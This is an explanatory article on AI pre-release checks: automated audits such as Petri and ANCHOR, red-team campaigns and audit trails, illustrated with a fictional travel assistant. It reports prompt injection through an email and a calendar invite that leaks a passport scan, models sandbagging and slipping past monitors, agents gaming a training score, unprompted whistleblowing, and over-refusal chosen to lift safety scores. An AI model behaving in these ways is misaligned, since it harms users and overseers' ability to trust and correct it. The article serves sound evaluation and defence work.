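# Automated audits, red teaming and audit trails as checks on AI systems before release

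## What are the three checks, and where do they enter a release decision?

Companies test their AI models before releasing them to the public. Most of these models are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text and that, with the right software connections, can also browse the web, run code or send an email. Their behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data rather than from instructions written line by line, so developers learn much of what a model does only after training, by trying it out. The results inform the decision about whether to release the model, to whom, and with which protections.

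Three practices supply a good part of the evidence for a release decision. In an automated audit, AI agents investigate whether a model tends to behave in unwanted ways and report what they find. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave or to defeat its safeguards, to find out what someone could make it do. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that lets other people work out later what the developer tested, what the results were and who approved the release.

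Suppose an AI assistant books travel. An auditor would check whether it ever buys a ticket without asking first. A red teamer would test whether a stranger's email to the customer could make the assistant give away a scan of her passport. Someone reading the audit trail a year later, perhaps after a complaint, would check whether anyone at the company had seen either problem before launch.

Evaluators distinguish what a model tends to do from what it is able to do. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from a test of specific capabilities. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that developers respond differently to each kind of finding. If a model is very good at hacking, the developer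 may make it decline certain requests from the general public. If it lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. An audit might find little wrong with a model that is highly skilled at breaking into computers but almost never does so unasked, even if a red team could get past its safeguards within hours.

In practice the two kinds of testing overlap. Auditor agents can test a target (the model or system under examination) quite aggressively, and red teams use programs as well as people. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company, which makes ChatGPT, ran new rounds of automated red teaming with in-house attackers before it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. The results of the two kinds of testing still mean different things. If the travel assistant buys tickets unasked during ordinary bookings,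 customers will probably encounter the problem. Most customers will never encounter a problem like the passport scan if an expert needed three days to extract it, though one determined attacker may be enough to do harm.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses "audit" for a structured process that checks an organisation's conduct against principles, regulations or norms. An automated audit instead examines how a model behaves. A company might follow every one of its own testing rules and still produce a model that lies to customers. The audit trail mostly supports audits in the older sense, since it concerns what people did and approved.

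### Models, systems and scores

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training, but customers use a larger system built around the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a fictional bank that offers a mortgage assistant. The bank's staff take a provider's model and train it further on customer-service transcripts. They write prompt templates, choose settings for the length and variety of the answers, connect the assistant to the product catalogue to look up current rates, and add rules that block inappropriate content. Then they release it to some of their customers. A change to a template or to the catalogue connection could alter the advice even if the model stays the same. If a customer later complains about an unsuitable mortgage, the bank has to know which combination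 of model, templates, settings, connections and rules was running that day.

The system's purpose matters too. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) borrows the term "intended use" from medical device regulation and points out that the same algorithm may carry drastically different risks depending on whether it is used to identify cats or tumours.

Testers therefore have to choose between testing the bare model and testing the complete system. The model is easier to test repeatably, but the system is closer to what people will use. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds more sources of variance. "It's a mess," she said. Whoever decides on a release probably needs both kinds of results, and needs to know which kind each result is.

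A benchmark score also differs from an audit finding. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and it yields a number that anyone can compare across models. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Those scores can mislead, depending on what the tests count. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, gives two examples from Anthropic's work. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal rate, though a person in distress may need sympathy and guidance towards human support. A user can also plan a romance scam by claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner and asking questions that each look harmless, so that the purpose is clear only from the whole conversation.

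An audit finding describes what the assistant did, under which conditions and in how many runs, with transcripts of those runs as evidence. Auditors can find problems that nobody had thought to write a test question for. However, findings are harder to compare between models than scores are, and readers have to judge how serious each one is. For example, two odd transcripts may deserve less weight than an unremarkable score over ten thousand prompts.

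### Origins

These checks were used in other fields before AI. Computer security has long used red teams, groups that think and act like attackers to find flaws in an organisation or its systems. When automated accounting systems appeared in the 1950s, as Raji and colleagues recount, financial auditors went on working by hand, "around the computer". In the 1970s the Equity Funding Corporation scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build more controls into those systems, and the need to audit the systems directly grew. Around 2020 AI researchers began to adapt these practices. Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit a product before launch, because outside audits tended to come after a system had harmed people and outsiders could see only a model's outputs. Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers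 run red-team exercises, that standards bodies develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses, and that a task force study outside auditing and how to pay for it. In 2021 *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* highlighted a proposal that combined independent risk assessment, standardised audit trails and independent checks on whether developers follow guidelines and regulations. AI agents began to do audit work some time after Raji and colleagues made their proposal, which assumed human auditors.

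### One release, from checkpoint to launch

The following example, in which a developer called Merrow makes the travel assistant, shows the order of events. All names and numbers in it are invented. The sequence roughly follows OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, which divides a model's lifecycle into research inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), internal deployment and external deployment.

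Before testing starts, Merrow's head of safety, Ruth Hallam, writes down two conditions for launch. The assistant may spend a customer's money without consent in no more than one in a thousand audit runs, and the red team must have no working attack that exposes identity documents. The chief executive agrees in writing that Hallam can hold the launch if either condition fails.

In March the training team picks checkpoint 41 as its candidate. Before anyone at Merrow may use it for real work, staff run a short set of tests in a sandbox, and the model stays there if it fails. OpenAI describes this kind of gate for Astra, "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" (alignment means, roughly, that a model acts as its developers intend). Merrow's audit trail for the release now shows which checkpoint was tested, the results and the name of the manager who approved it for internal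 use.

During internal deployment, the next stage, two hundred employees use the assistant for their own trips while monitoring software checks for problems. The public has no access, but the assistant can already send email and spend money, so the manager who approved this step made a smaller release decision. The employees' complaints also give the testers some problems to investigate.

Auditor agents pose as customers in 2,000 simulated bookings. In 14 of them, the assistant buys a non-refundable ticket without asking, mostly when a fare is about to expire. Hallam receives a description of the behaviour, the transcripts, and the rate under those test conditions. Meanwhile, the red team attacks the complete product, including its filters. After two days, one member hides an instruction in a hotel's confirmation email, and the assistant forwards a passport scan to an outside address. Hallam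 receives an attack that her own staff can repeat, with a note of the time, skill and access it took.

Both conditions have failed, so Merrow's engineers retrain the model to ask before it buys, which produces checkpoint 44. They also add a filter that strips instructions out of incoming email, which changes the system but not the model. The results for checkpoint 41 are now out of date, so the testers start again. This time the auditor agents see one unauthorised purchase in 2,000 bookings. The filter stops the hotel email, but the red team gets the same passport scan out through a calendar invitation. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described this cycle to NPR as testing, then fixes, then more testing before the developer decides.

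At sign-off, Hallam has the audit report, the red team's report, a list of open problems, and the trail that ties each result to a checkpoint and a configuration. She could delay the release or launch to a small group, but she chooses to remove the assistant's access to calendars. She asks the red team to confirm that this closes the route, and approves checkpoint 44 in that configuration only. Her approval goes into the trail with her reasons and the condition that calendar access stays off until the red team has tested it again. Ojewale and colleagues ask for this sort of entry. They want approvals and waivers recorded beside the technical events, along with what the developer tested and which limitations it knew of at sign-off. They complain that ordinary development tools often leave out who approved a change, under what conditions and why.

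At launch, Merrow publishes a system card, a report describing the model's tests and their results. The card describes the model at one point in time, but Merrow keeps adding to the audit trail after launch. When a product manager wants to restore calendar access in June, he can see from the trail why it is off and whose approval he needs.

### Why a finding does not stop a release

The audit report gave Hallam evidence, but she could hold back checkpoint 41 only because she had a written condition and the authority to apply it. Without the condition, a sales director could plausibly have called 14 purchases in 2,000 bookings, or 0.7 per cent, rare. Hallam could only have advised if she had lacked the authority.

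Raji and colleagues similarly noted that the results of internal audits can be ambiguous, so auditors have to identify the decision makers who can act on them. Their paper also warns against treating metrics as ends in themselves when deciding whether a system is acceptable for release. One of its hypothetical products screens for child abuse. False alarms may separate families, and missed cases may leave a child injured or dead. Testers can measure both error rates, but someone has to make a value judgment about how many errors of one kind to accept in exchange for fewer of the other before the company can use those rates to decide on release.

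In OpenAI's handling of Astra, a capability threshold changed the terms of a release without preventing it. The company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out levels of dangerous capability. If OpenAI judges a model's risk unacceptable, it commits to delaying deployment or adding safeguards until the risk comes down, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, after preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at Critical. The designation means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work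 out how to exploit them without a human directing every step. Two days later OpenAI released it with stronger protections, as the framework allows.

At the same launch, OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past them during sabotage tasks. This finding had a milder consequence, as OpenAI released the model and said it was still investigating. It noted that these results came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations. That argument is reasonable, but another reviewer could have reached the opposite conclusion from the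 same evidence, because good alignment results are less reassuring for a model that can hide poor behaviour and may recognise when it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

Developers also write these thresholds themselves and can change them. In August OpenAI said it was revising its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI has a fair case for revising it, since much of the text dates from 2023. But outsiders can rely little on a limit that a company revises just as the limit begins to constrain it, unless they can see both versions and the reasons for the change.

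Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the same weakness. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits it with giving senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust veto points over big advances in capability. But Anthropic can change the contents at any time, and he reads the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". NPR reported that, as of September 2026, no law required developers to bring in outside evaluators, whether for a few days of testing or for an embedded assessment with access to internal systems and staff. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators.

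## How does an automated audit work, step by step?

A developer can run audits like Merrow's with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each run involves three language models. An auditor agent builds a scenario and exchanges messages with the target, and a judge then scores the transcript against a written rubric.

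Researchers can do the same work by hand, writing the fake emails and documents, running the model and reading every transcript, but this is slow. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that an experiment on whether models depend on their written reasoning took more than an afternoon to build from scratch and about 15 minutes to rebuild with Petri.

### One run, from seed to score

Suppose Merrow wants to know whether its assistant admits when a booking has gone wrong. This example is fictional, but each step works as it does in Petri. A tester first writes a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario in ordinary language. She asks the auditor agent to play a customer who wants to fly to Lisbon on Friday the 9th. She specifies that the assistant should have tools for searching flights, booking them and sending email, and that the booking tool should return a confirmation for Saturday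 the 10th. She also tells the auditor never to point out the wrong date while playing the customer.

Many of Petri's sample seeds are about this long. Anthropic recommends concrete detail because models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, although they can produce good variations once a person has written the first version. Some seeds are odd, such as one that has instructions for the auditor agent to try to make the target misbehave while communicating with it only in up and down arrows.

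The auditor agent makes a plan and carries it out with a small set of actions. According to Anthropic, it can set the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), send messages, create tools, make up the results when the target uses them, roll the conversation back, and end it. It can also "prefill" a reply by writing the target's first few words and letting the target continue. In Merrow's run, the auditor agent sets the target up as a travel assistant with three tools, calls itself Joan and asks for a Friday flight. The booking tool isn't connected to an airline, so when the target calls it, the auditor agent writes a reply with a price, a reference number and Saturday's date.

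Joan asks if everything is in order. The target answers that the confirmation is for Saturday and offers to change it. The auditor agent then rolls the conversation back to just before Joan's question and tries another branch. This time, instead of asking a question, Joan says she has just told her sister the good news and thanks the assistant for making it so easy. The target replies that it is glad to help and that she is all set for Lisbon. The auditor agent then ends the conversation.

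Rollback lets the auditor agent try several approaches on a target that has no memory of the earlier ones. Early versions of Petri's auditor hardly used it. When a target refused something, they rephrased the request slightly or pushed harder, and mostly got more refusals. Anthropic therefore rewrote the auditor's instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks. The number of branches the auditor tried matters when interpreting the results, because a lapse in one of two branches is more worrying than in one of fifteen.

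The judge first picks out quotations from the transcript, then uses them to write a summary and to score each dimension from 1 to 10, where a high score usually means worse behaviour. Anthropic found that judges invent fewer details when they have to quote first. Merrow's judge quotes the Saturday confirmation, the cheerful reply, and a line of visible reasoning in which the target notices the date. It scores the target 7 for deceiving the user and 1 for self-preservation, which never came up.

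The tester sorts the transcripts by score and reads the worst ones. In one that scored 7, the target's reasoning shows that it planned to point out the wrong date in the confirmation email, but the auditor agent ended the conversation before the target could send it. She rewrites the seed so that the run continues until the target sends the email, then runs it 40 times. The email points out the wrong date in all but three runs. She reports three failures in 40 runs, with their transcripts, and drops the score of 7.

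### What the first release found

For Petri's launch, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. It used five models from three companies as both auditors and judges, in all 25 combinations, so that the results would not depend on a single model's preferences. Each target model therefore had 555 conversations and received 2,775 sets of scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did about equally well on most dimensions. On the broadest one, "misaligned behavior", both scored roughly 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o and some of Google's Gemini models scored above 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users most, though every model's average deception score was below 0.08. These low averages are not very reassuring, because most of the 111 seeds do not try to provoke deception and a different mix would give different averages. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing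 models.

Even the comparison needs some care, because Anthropic's tool ranked Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first by a slight margin, and Anthropic had tuned the judge's instructions for another of its models, Claude Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, so Anthropic expected some of the model's scores, such as the one for self-preservation, to understate the problem slightly.

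The launch also included a closer study of whistleblowing. Anthropic placed models as autonomous agents inside fictional companies, gave them routine tasks such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported much less often when they had a human user to answer to, or when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. But some still tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the documents said this was harmless. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models were partly reacting to story elements such as secretive messages and hidden files, rather than to any harm. The researchers found this by reading transcripts and then designing a controlled test, since an average score would not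 have shown it.

### Making the scenarios more realistic

A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) tried to remove the clues that reveal a test. It separates clues that are part of the test itself from those that come from sloppy staging. In Merrow's run, the Saturday confirmation has to be kept because without it there would be nothing to admit, but a booking reference of 12345 could be removed.

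Version 2.0 includes two changes meant to make the staged scenarios more realistic. A separate model, the realism classifier, checks each of the auditor agent's actions before the target sees it and sends back any that look implausible for rewriting. Anthropic's staff also edited the existing seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing phrases that hinted that nobody was watching, and moving the opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation. They also wrote 70 new seeds, for a total of 181.

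Anthropic tested the two changes on ten models. Among the Claude models, the classifier alone cut evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2 per cent, the edited seeds alone by 21.7 per cent, and both together by 47.3 per cent. These figures count only cases where the target said in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expected unstated recognition to fall too but had no firm evidence of how much. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when Anthropic's staff read the transcripts, they found that some targets had missed the better-hidden opportunities to do so. A lower score on that dimension could therefore mean that a model was safer or that it hadn't noticed the opportunity.

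Using material from real products also makes audits more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They measured realism with a "realism win rate", which tracks how hard it is to tell an audit transcript from real use. In audits for reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a task while missing its purpose), the win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so at least in this case the less realistic audits had not been badly misleading.

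Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, so that people would see the results as independent of any AI company. On 8 May, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer and the release of version 3.0. Meridian Labs now works on the tool with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had already made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. The handover makes the software more independent, but a developer that runs Petri on its own model still chooses the seeds, the auditor and the judge.

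Version 3.0 separates the auditor's code from the target's, so users can change one without the other. It also has an add-on for coding agents called Dish. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the target runs inside the real Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI software, with its real system prompt and tools. The auditor still plays the user and makes up most tool results. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the auditor can also rewrite details that the software inserts, such as the name of the working folder, if they would contradict the scenario.

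Interpreting a Petri score requires knowing the audit's settings. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a default audit of more than 170 seeds, up to 30 turns each and 38 scoring dimensions, with the realism filter switched off, so a tester who accepts the defaults misses one of version 2.0's main improvements. Meridian Labs' release notes describe two smaller problems. If the realism model refuses to read something, the auditor's action goes ahead unchecked. If the judge refuses to score a transcript, Petri keeps the transcript but leaves the score blank. A judge is most likely to refuse when the content is nasty, so someone should read the unscored transcripts.

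### Three auditor agents with different jobs

Version 3.0 also connects Petri to Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which tests one chosen behaviour in depth, whereas Petri looks for many. Anthropic had divided auditing in a similar way in 2025, when *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three kinds of agent.

The investigator starts with a model that may have something wrong with it and chooses how to investigate it. It can chat with the model, analyse data, and use interpretability tools, which partly show what happens inside a model as it produces text. It then explains what appears to be wrong.

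The evaluation agent starts from a behaviour someone has already named. It writes scenarios that should bring out the behaviour, runs them and scores the answers. People can then repeat the resulting test on other models. The third agent does broad red teaming. It holds many conversations with the target to look for anything odd, and people then read the most interesting ones. Petri is closest to this design.

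If Merrow's employees complained that the assistant seemed to favour one airline, the investigator could look for the cause, perhaps a batch of training examples. The evaluation agent could measure how often checkpoints 41 and 44 showed this bias. The red-teaming agent might never test questions about airlines, but it could find a problem that no employee had noticed. Anthropic tried all three agents on models with planted faults, and the agents found some of the faults and missed others. It also used auditing agents in its assessment of Claude 4 before release.

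### Agents that act through a command line

Coding agents such as Claude Code work through a command line, typing instructions to a computer, and can take hundreds of actions in one session. An auditor has to check what such an agent did as well as what it said. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, July 2026) presents an auditing system for these agents. The system focuses on misuse by a malicious user, so it is closer to red teaming than Petri usually is.

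Song and Qi drew their scenarios from 5,770 American court opinions. They used a language model to pick out 2,296 crimes in which a computer would have helped, and ended up with 836 tasks that passed their checks. Their auditor agent plays a user who wants one of these tasks done and keeps trying after the first refusal. It keeps a to-do list and reads the files the target produces, so it can see whether the target finished the work or only said it would. If the target refuses midway, the system restores the files to the last saved version, an idea borrowed from Petri's rollback, and the auditor agent tries something else. The target writes real files, but a language model makes up the responses of the email, database and cloud services.

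The results depended heavily on the auditor. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every task when it received the request directly, and 81 per cent when a specially trained model wrote a single, more persuasive request. It refused none of 30 tasks when tested by the full auditor agent, which needed about 20 turns on average. The seven other models also ended with no refusals, and the auditor needed only four or five turns on average for the five open ones.

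For comparison, Song and Qi ran Petri against Haiku 4.5, and the target refused 78.6 per cent of the time. When they gave Petri's auditor their own court-based tasks, instructions to play a villain and a stronger underlying model, the target refused 82.6 per cent of the time. Petri's designers built it mainly to find subtler problems than outright crime, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But it shows that a high refusal rate means little without a description of the auditor. In another test, Song and Qi replaced their trained auditor model with the ordinary version, which refused to draw up a plan in all ten cases. An auditor's own safety training can therefore make a target look safer than it is.

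The estimates of how much harm the files could do if used are less convincing than the refusal figures. They came from a single judge model, and nobody could check them. The eight models were also small or fairly old by late 2026, so the zero may not hold for current ones.

### What an auditor can miss

An automated audit mostly finds the kinds of problems its seeds point towards. If nobody at Merrow thinks to ask whether the assistant treats customers differently when they write in Portuguese, the audit may not include a run in Portuguese. More seeds help, and so do auditor agents that improvise, but Anthropic still wanted a person to set the goals and supply the ideas. It said the 111 seeds in its first release were too few to cover many unusual cases.

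Simulated tools are difficult in a different way, because the auditor agent has to invent a consistent world as it goes. It may struggle to produce believable output from complicated software or to get a large calculation right. Small mistakes can also reveal the test. In one of Petri's example transcripts, some messages carried dates from 2024, which a model with later training data could recognise as out of date. The auditor's writing style is another clue. When Anthropic compared messages from its simulated users with real people's chat messages, the simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

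Auditor agents also make mistakes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro served as the auditor, it confused its role with the target's in about 10 per cent of transcripts. In some of the whistleblowing runs, the auditor agent's messages included leading questions, such as whether any authorities ought to know. A target that then contacts the authorities may only be following that suggestion, so the run is weak evidence of what it would do on its own.

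### How far judges agree with people

Petri's judge models can give different scores to the same transcript. When Anthropic had the same judge score the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging several scores would reduce this noise but would not remove a consistent bias, and Anthropic found signs of bias in some judges. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but was closer to the other judges on the remaining models. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10 and underrated worrying transcripts, so Anthropic advised against using it as the only judge.

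None of this measures how often the judge agrees with people, and Anthropic published no such figure with Petri. It recommended that users check the judge against a small set of transcripts they had read themselves. ANCHOR offers one limited measurement. Three judge models voted on whether each rewritten task still described the original crime, and Song and Qi then reviewed 30 of the 836 tasks that passed. They agreed fully with the judges on 26 (87 per cent). The other four were vaguer than the original but would still have helped a criminal. The check covered only task descriptions, which are shorter and easier to judge than a long agent run. It also left out the 142 tasks the judges rejected, so it cannot show how many of those the judges got wrong.

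In the same study, the judge wrongly marked two GPT-5.2 runs as refusals because it relied on the target's wording. People who checked the runs found that the target had done all the harmful work but described it in the language of safety, for instance by calling covert surveillance "facility security".

Errors like this are hard to find because people usually read the transcripts with the worst scores. They will notice when a judge has raised a false alarm, but they may never open a transcript that a judge has wrongly passed. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes the same problem in a search for sabotage. It relied on the target's reasoning for evidence, which still took manual reading, and acknowledged that the AI agents used to narrow down the transcripts might have discarded real cases. Reading a random sample of the transcripts a judge passed would at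 least give a rough idea of how many cases it misses.

### Training against the score

An audit score is most informative when nobody has trained the target to do well on that audit. Once training rewards the score, the target can raise it by behaving better or by doing something else that the judge scores highly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports experiments from an Anthropic research programme in which both happened.

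Their researchers were AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents proposed ways to train a small model out of one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), tested each proposal and tried to improve on it. The measure of success was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

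In the main experiments, the agents optimised for several public benchmarks at once and did not train against Petri, which served as a final test. The best methods improved Petri scores for almost all of the ten failures, so the gains extended beyond the benchmarks.

They were more fragile when the agents had a single benchmark to optimise. One team worked on prompt injection, the trick behind the hotel email that fooled Merrow's assistant. It closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on its own benchmark, but 2.0 per cent and minus 11.9 per cent on two related ones. The negative figure means that the model did worse after training. Further gains on the benchmarks also seemed to bring smaller and smaller improvements on Petri. For deception, where a lower Petri score is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the overall winner 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four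 methods for each of two failures, and they present this levelling-off as an open question.

They then let the agents optimise directly for Petri scores. Two teams of twelve agents worked for a week on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Each new version went through 548 adversarial conversations, and a judge scored it on ten kinds of failure, with lower scores being better. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger.

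The easiest way to score better was to refuse more requests. Chen and colleagues expected this, so they rejected any version that refused more harmless requests, or showed more evaluation awareness, than the untrained model. On their combined scale, where 100 would mean closing every gap, the best accepted version of the smaller model scored 21.61, while the best rejected version scored 48.02. Of 73 rejections, 69 involved excessive refusal. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have chosen the version that scored 48.02 and ended up with a less helpful assistant.

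The accepted winner passed the refusal check with no margin, as one would expect when agents spend a week searching close to a limit. The check also used the same judge and conversations as the safety score, so a blind spot in that judge could affect both. Agents can also gain points by luck. In the main experiments, a monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score.

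Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a model close to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, again using Petri scores as the goal. With about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 per cent of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 per cent. A small, well-chosen set of examples may achieve much of what the full training does, or the examples may mostly have trained the checkpoint on what this audit measures. Scores from the same audit cannot distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic calls evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and says the study did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment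 research could persuade people that a badly misaligned AI is safe even if none of the AI agents involved is trying to deceive them.

Developers can run into a mild version of this without automated researchers. Merrow retrained its assistant to stop the unauthorised purchases, then ran the same audit on checkpoint 44. If the new training examples looked much like the audit's bookings, the assistant may have improved mainly on bookings of that kind. Merrow could find out by auditing checkpoint 44 again with seeds that its training team has never seen.

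## How is red teaming done, and what do its results mean?

Merrow would learn more from new seeds about how its assistant treats ordinary customers, but little about what a stranger could make the assistant do after a week of trying. It needs its red team to find that out.

### Planning a campaign

Before the attacks begin, Ruth Hallam and the leader of the red team write a one-page plan. The harm they are testing for is an outsider obtaining a customer's identity documents. They assume an attacker who knows the customer's email address and writes well, but cannot program and has no access to Merrow's systems. The target is checkpoint 41 inside the complete product, with its filters on. Three people get five working days and enough computing time for 5,000 automated attempts. An attack counts as a success if a passport scan reaches an outside address in at least three of ten repeats. After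 a fix, the team will rerun the attack that worked and spend two more days looking for variants.

An international network of government AI institutes describes a similar order in its guidance for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). Evaluators first set their objectives and choose their evaluations, then design the protocol and run experiments to see how much capability they can draw out of the model.

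A red-teaming plan has to name the exact version being tested because safeguards around a model can change the result considerably. In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection against models using tools, according to VentureBeat, the defences held 96 per cent of the time, and 99.4 per cent with additional safeguards. The result also depends on how testers access the model. Anthropic advises evaluators against using the programming interface to test a claim about a consumer chatbot, or using a chatbot to test a risk that arises in technical work with a tool such as Claude Code.

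Testers also disagree about what counts as a success. Much of the published work concerns jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to produce what its developer's policies forbid. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) says his red team at the UK's AI Security Institute looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which work reliably across many harmful requests, rather than one-off lapses such as a single toxic reply. In the tests behind *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the security nonprofit FAR.AI requires an attack to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. Even a universal jailbreak shows only that the model complied. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) cautions that compliance does not show whether the answer was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

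The retest also needs planning. Kumari reports that Anthropic separates tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change altered the behaviour. Merrow retrained the model and added a filter, so if the team reruns the hotel email only against checkpoint 44 with the filter on, it will learn that the attack now fails but not which change stopped it. A second run with the filter off would show whether the retraining helped, which Merrow will want to know before anyone proposes removing the filter.

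### Experts, crowds and programs

A small expert team can recognise a dangerous answer and follow up an odd reply that a program would discard. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four experts at the UK institute trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied. So even an expert team's result may depend heavily on software. It also depends on which experts took part and what they already knew, and few people have the necessary expertise.

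Public competitions bring in far more attackers. The UK institute ran one with Gray Swan AI in which people attacked AI agents in a range of situations. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymised models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and broke every model. The article attributes these figures to the institute's own evaluations, but they probably come from this competition. The success rate was about 3.4%, averaged over skilled and unskilled people, easy and hard situations, and weak and strong models, so it is a poor estimate of the risk to any one product.

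The competition was more informative about differences between models. The institute compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found that the two were only weakly correlated (R² = 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). Davies says there is a slight trend towards smarter models seeing through attacks, as some people had expected, but attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to companies investing in them, for instance in separate programs that watch for harmful conversations.

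In a bounty programme, a developer pays outsiders who report a way round its safeguards. The UK institute mentions these programmes as a way to identify attacks that are already spreading online. A bounty can run for months and reach people the developer would not have thought to hire. However, a month without reports is hard to interpret, because people who try and fail have no reason to report their attempts.

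Automated attackers usually work in a loop. The setup is like a Petri audit, but an attacker replaces the auditor and the judge checks each reply as it arrives. If a reply does not meet the rule for success, the attacker uses it to plan the next message. The loop continues until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

*CompanionSafe* (2026) applies a version of this to AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. The attacker plays a user and knows which unsafe behaviour it is supposed to bring out. The target sees only its own character description and the conversation, so its instructions don't reveal the purpose. The judge then labels the whole conversation safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, identifies the turns that show this. The study generated 1,300 conversations at each of four lengths, which would be a lot of work for human testers. *A red-team study of Anthropic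 Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* was larger, with hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful requests.

Automated searches can also look for failures that need no attacker. Anthropic describes abstractive red-teaming, which searches for kinds of ordinary requests that lead a model to break its developer's rules for its character. Across seven models and 12 principles, it found failures such as models enthusiastically recommending contraband in response to innocent questions. A customer could trigger such a failure by accident, so these findings are closer to the results of an automated audit with Petri than to a jailbreak.

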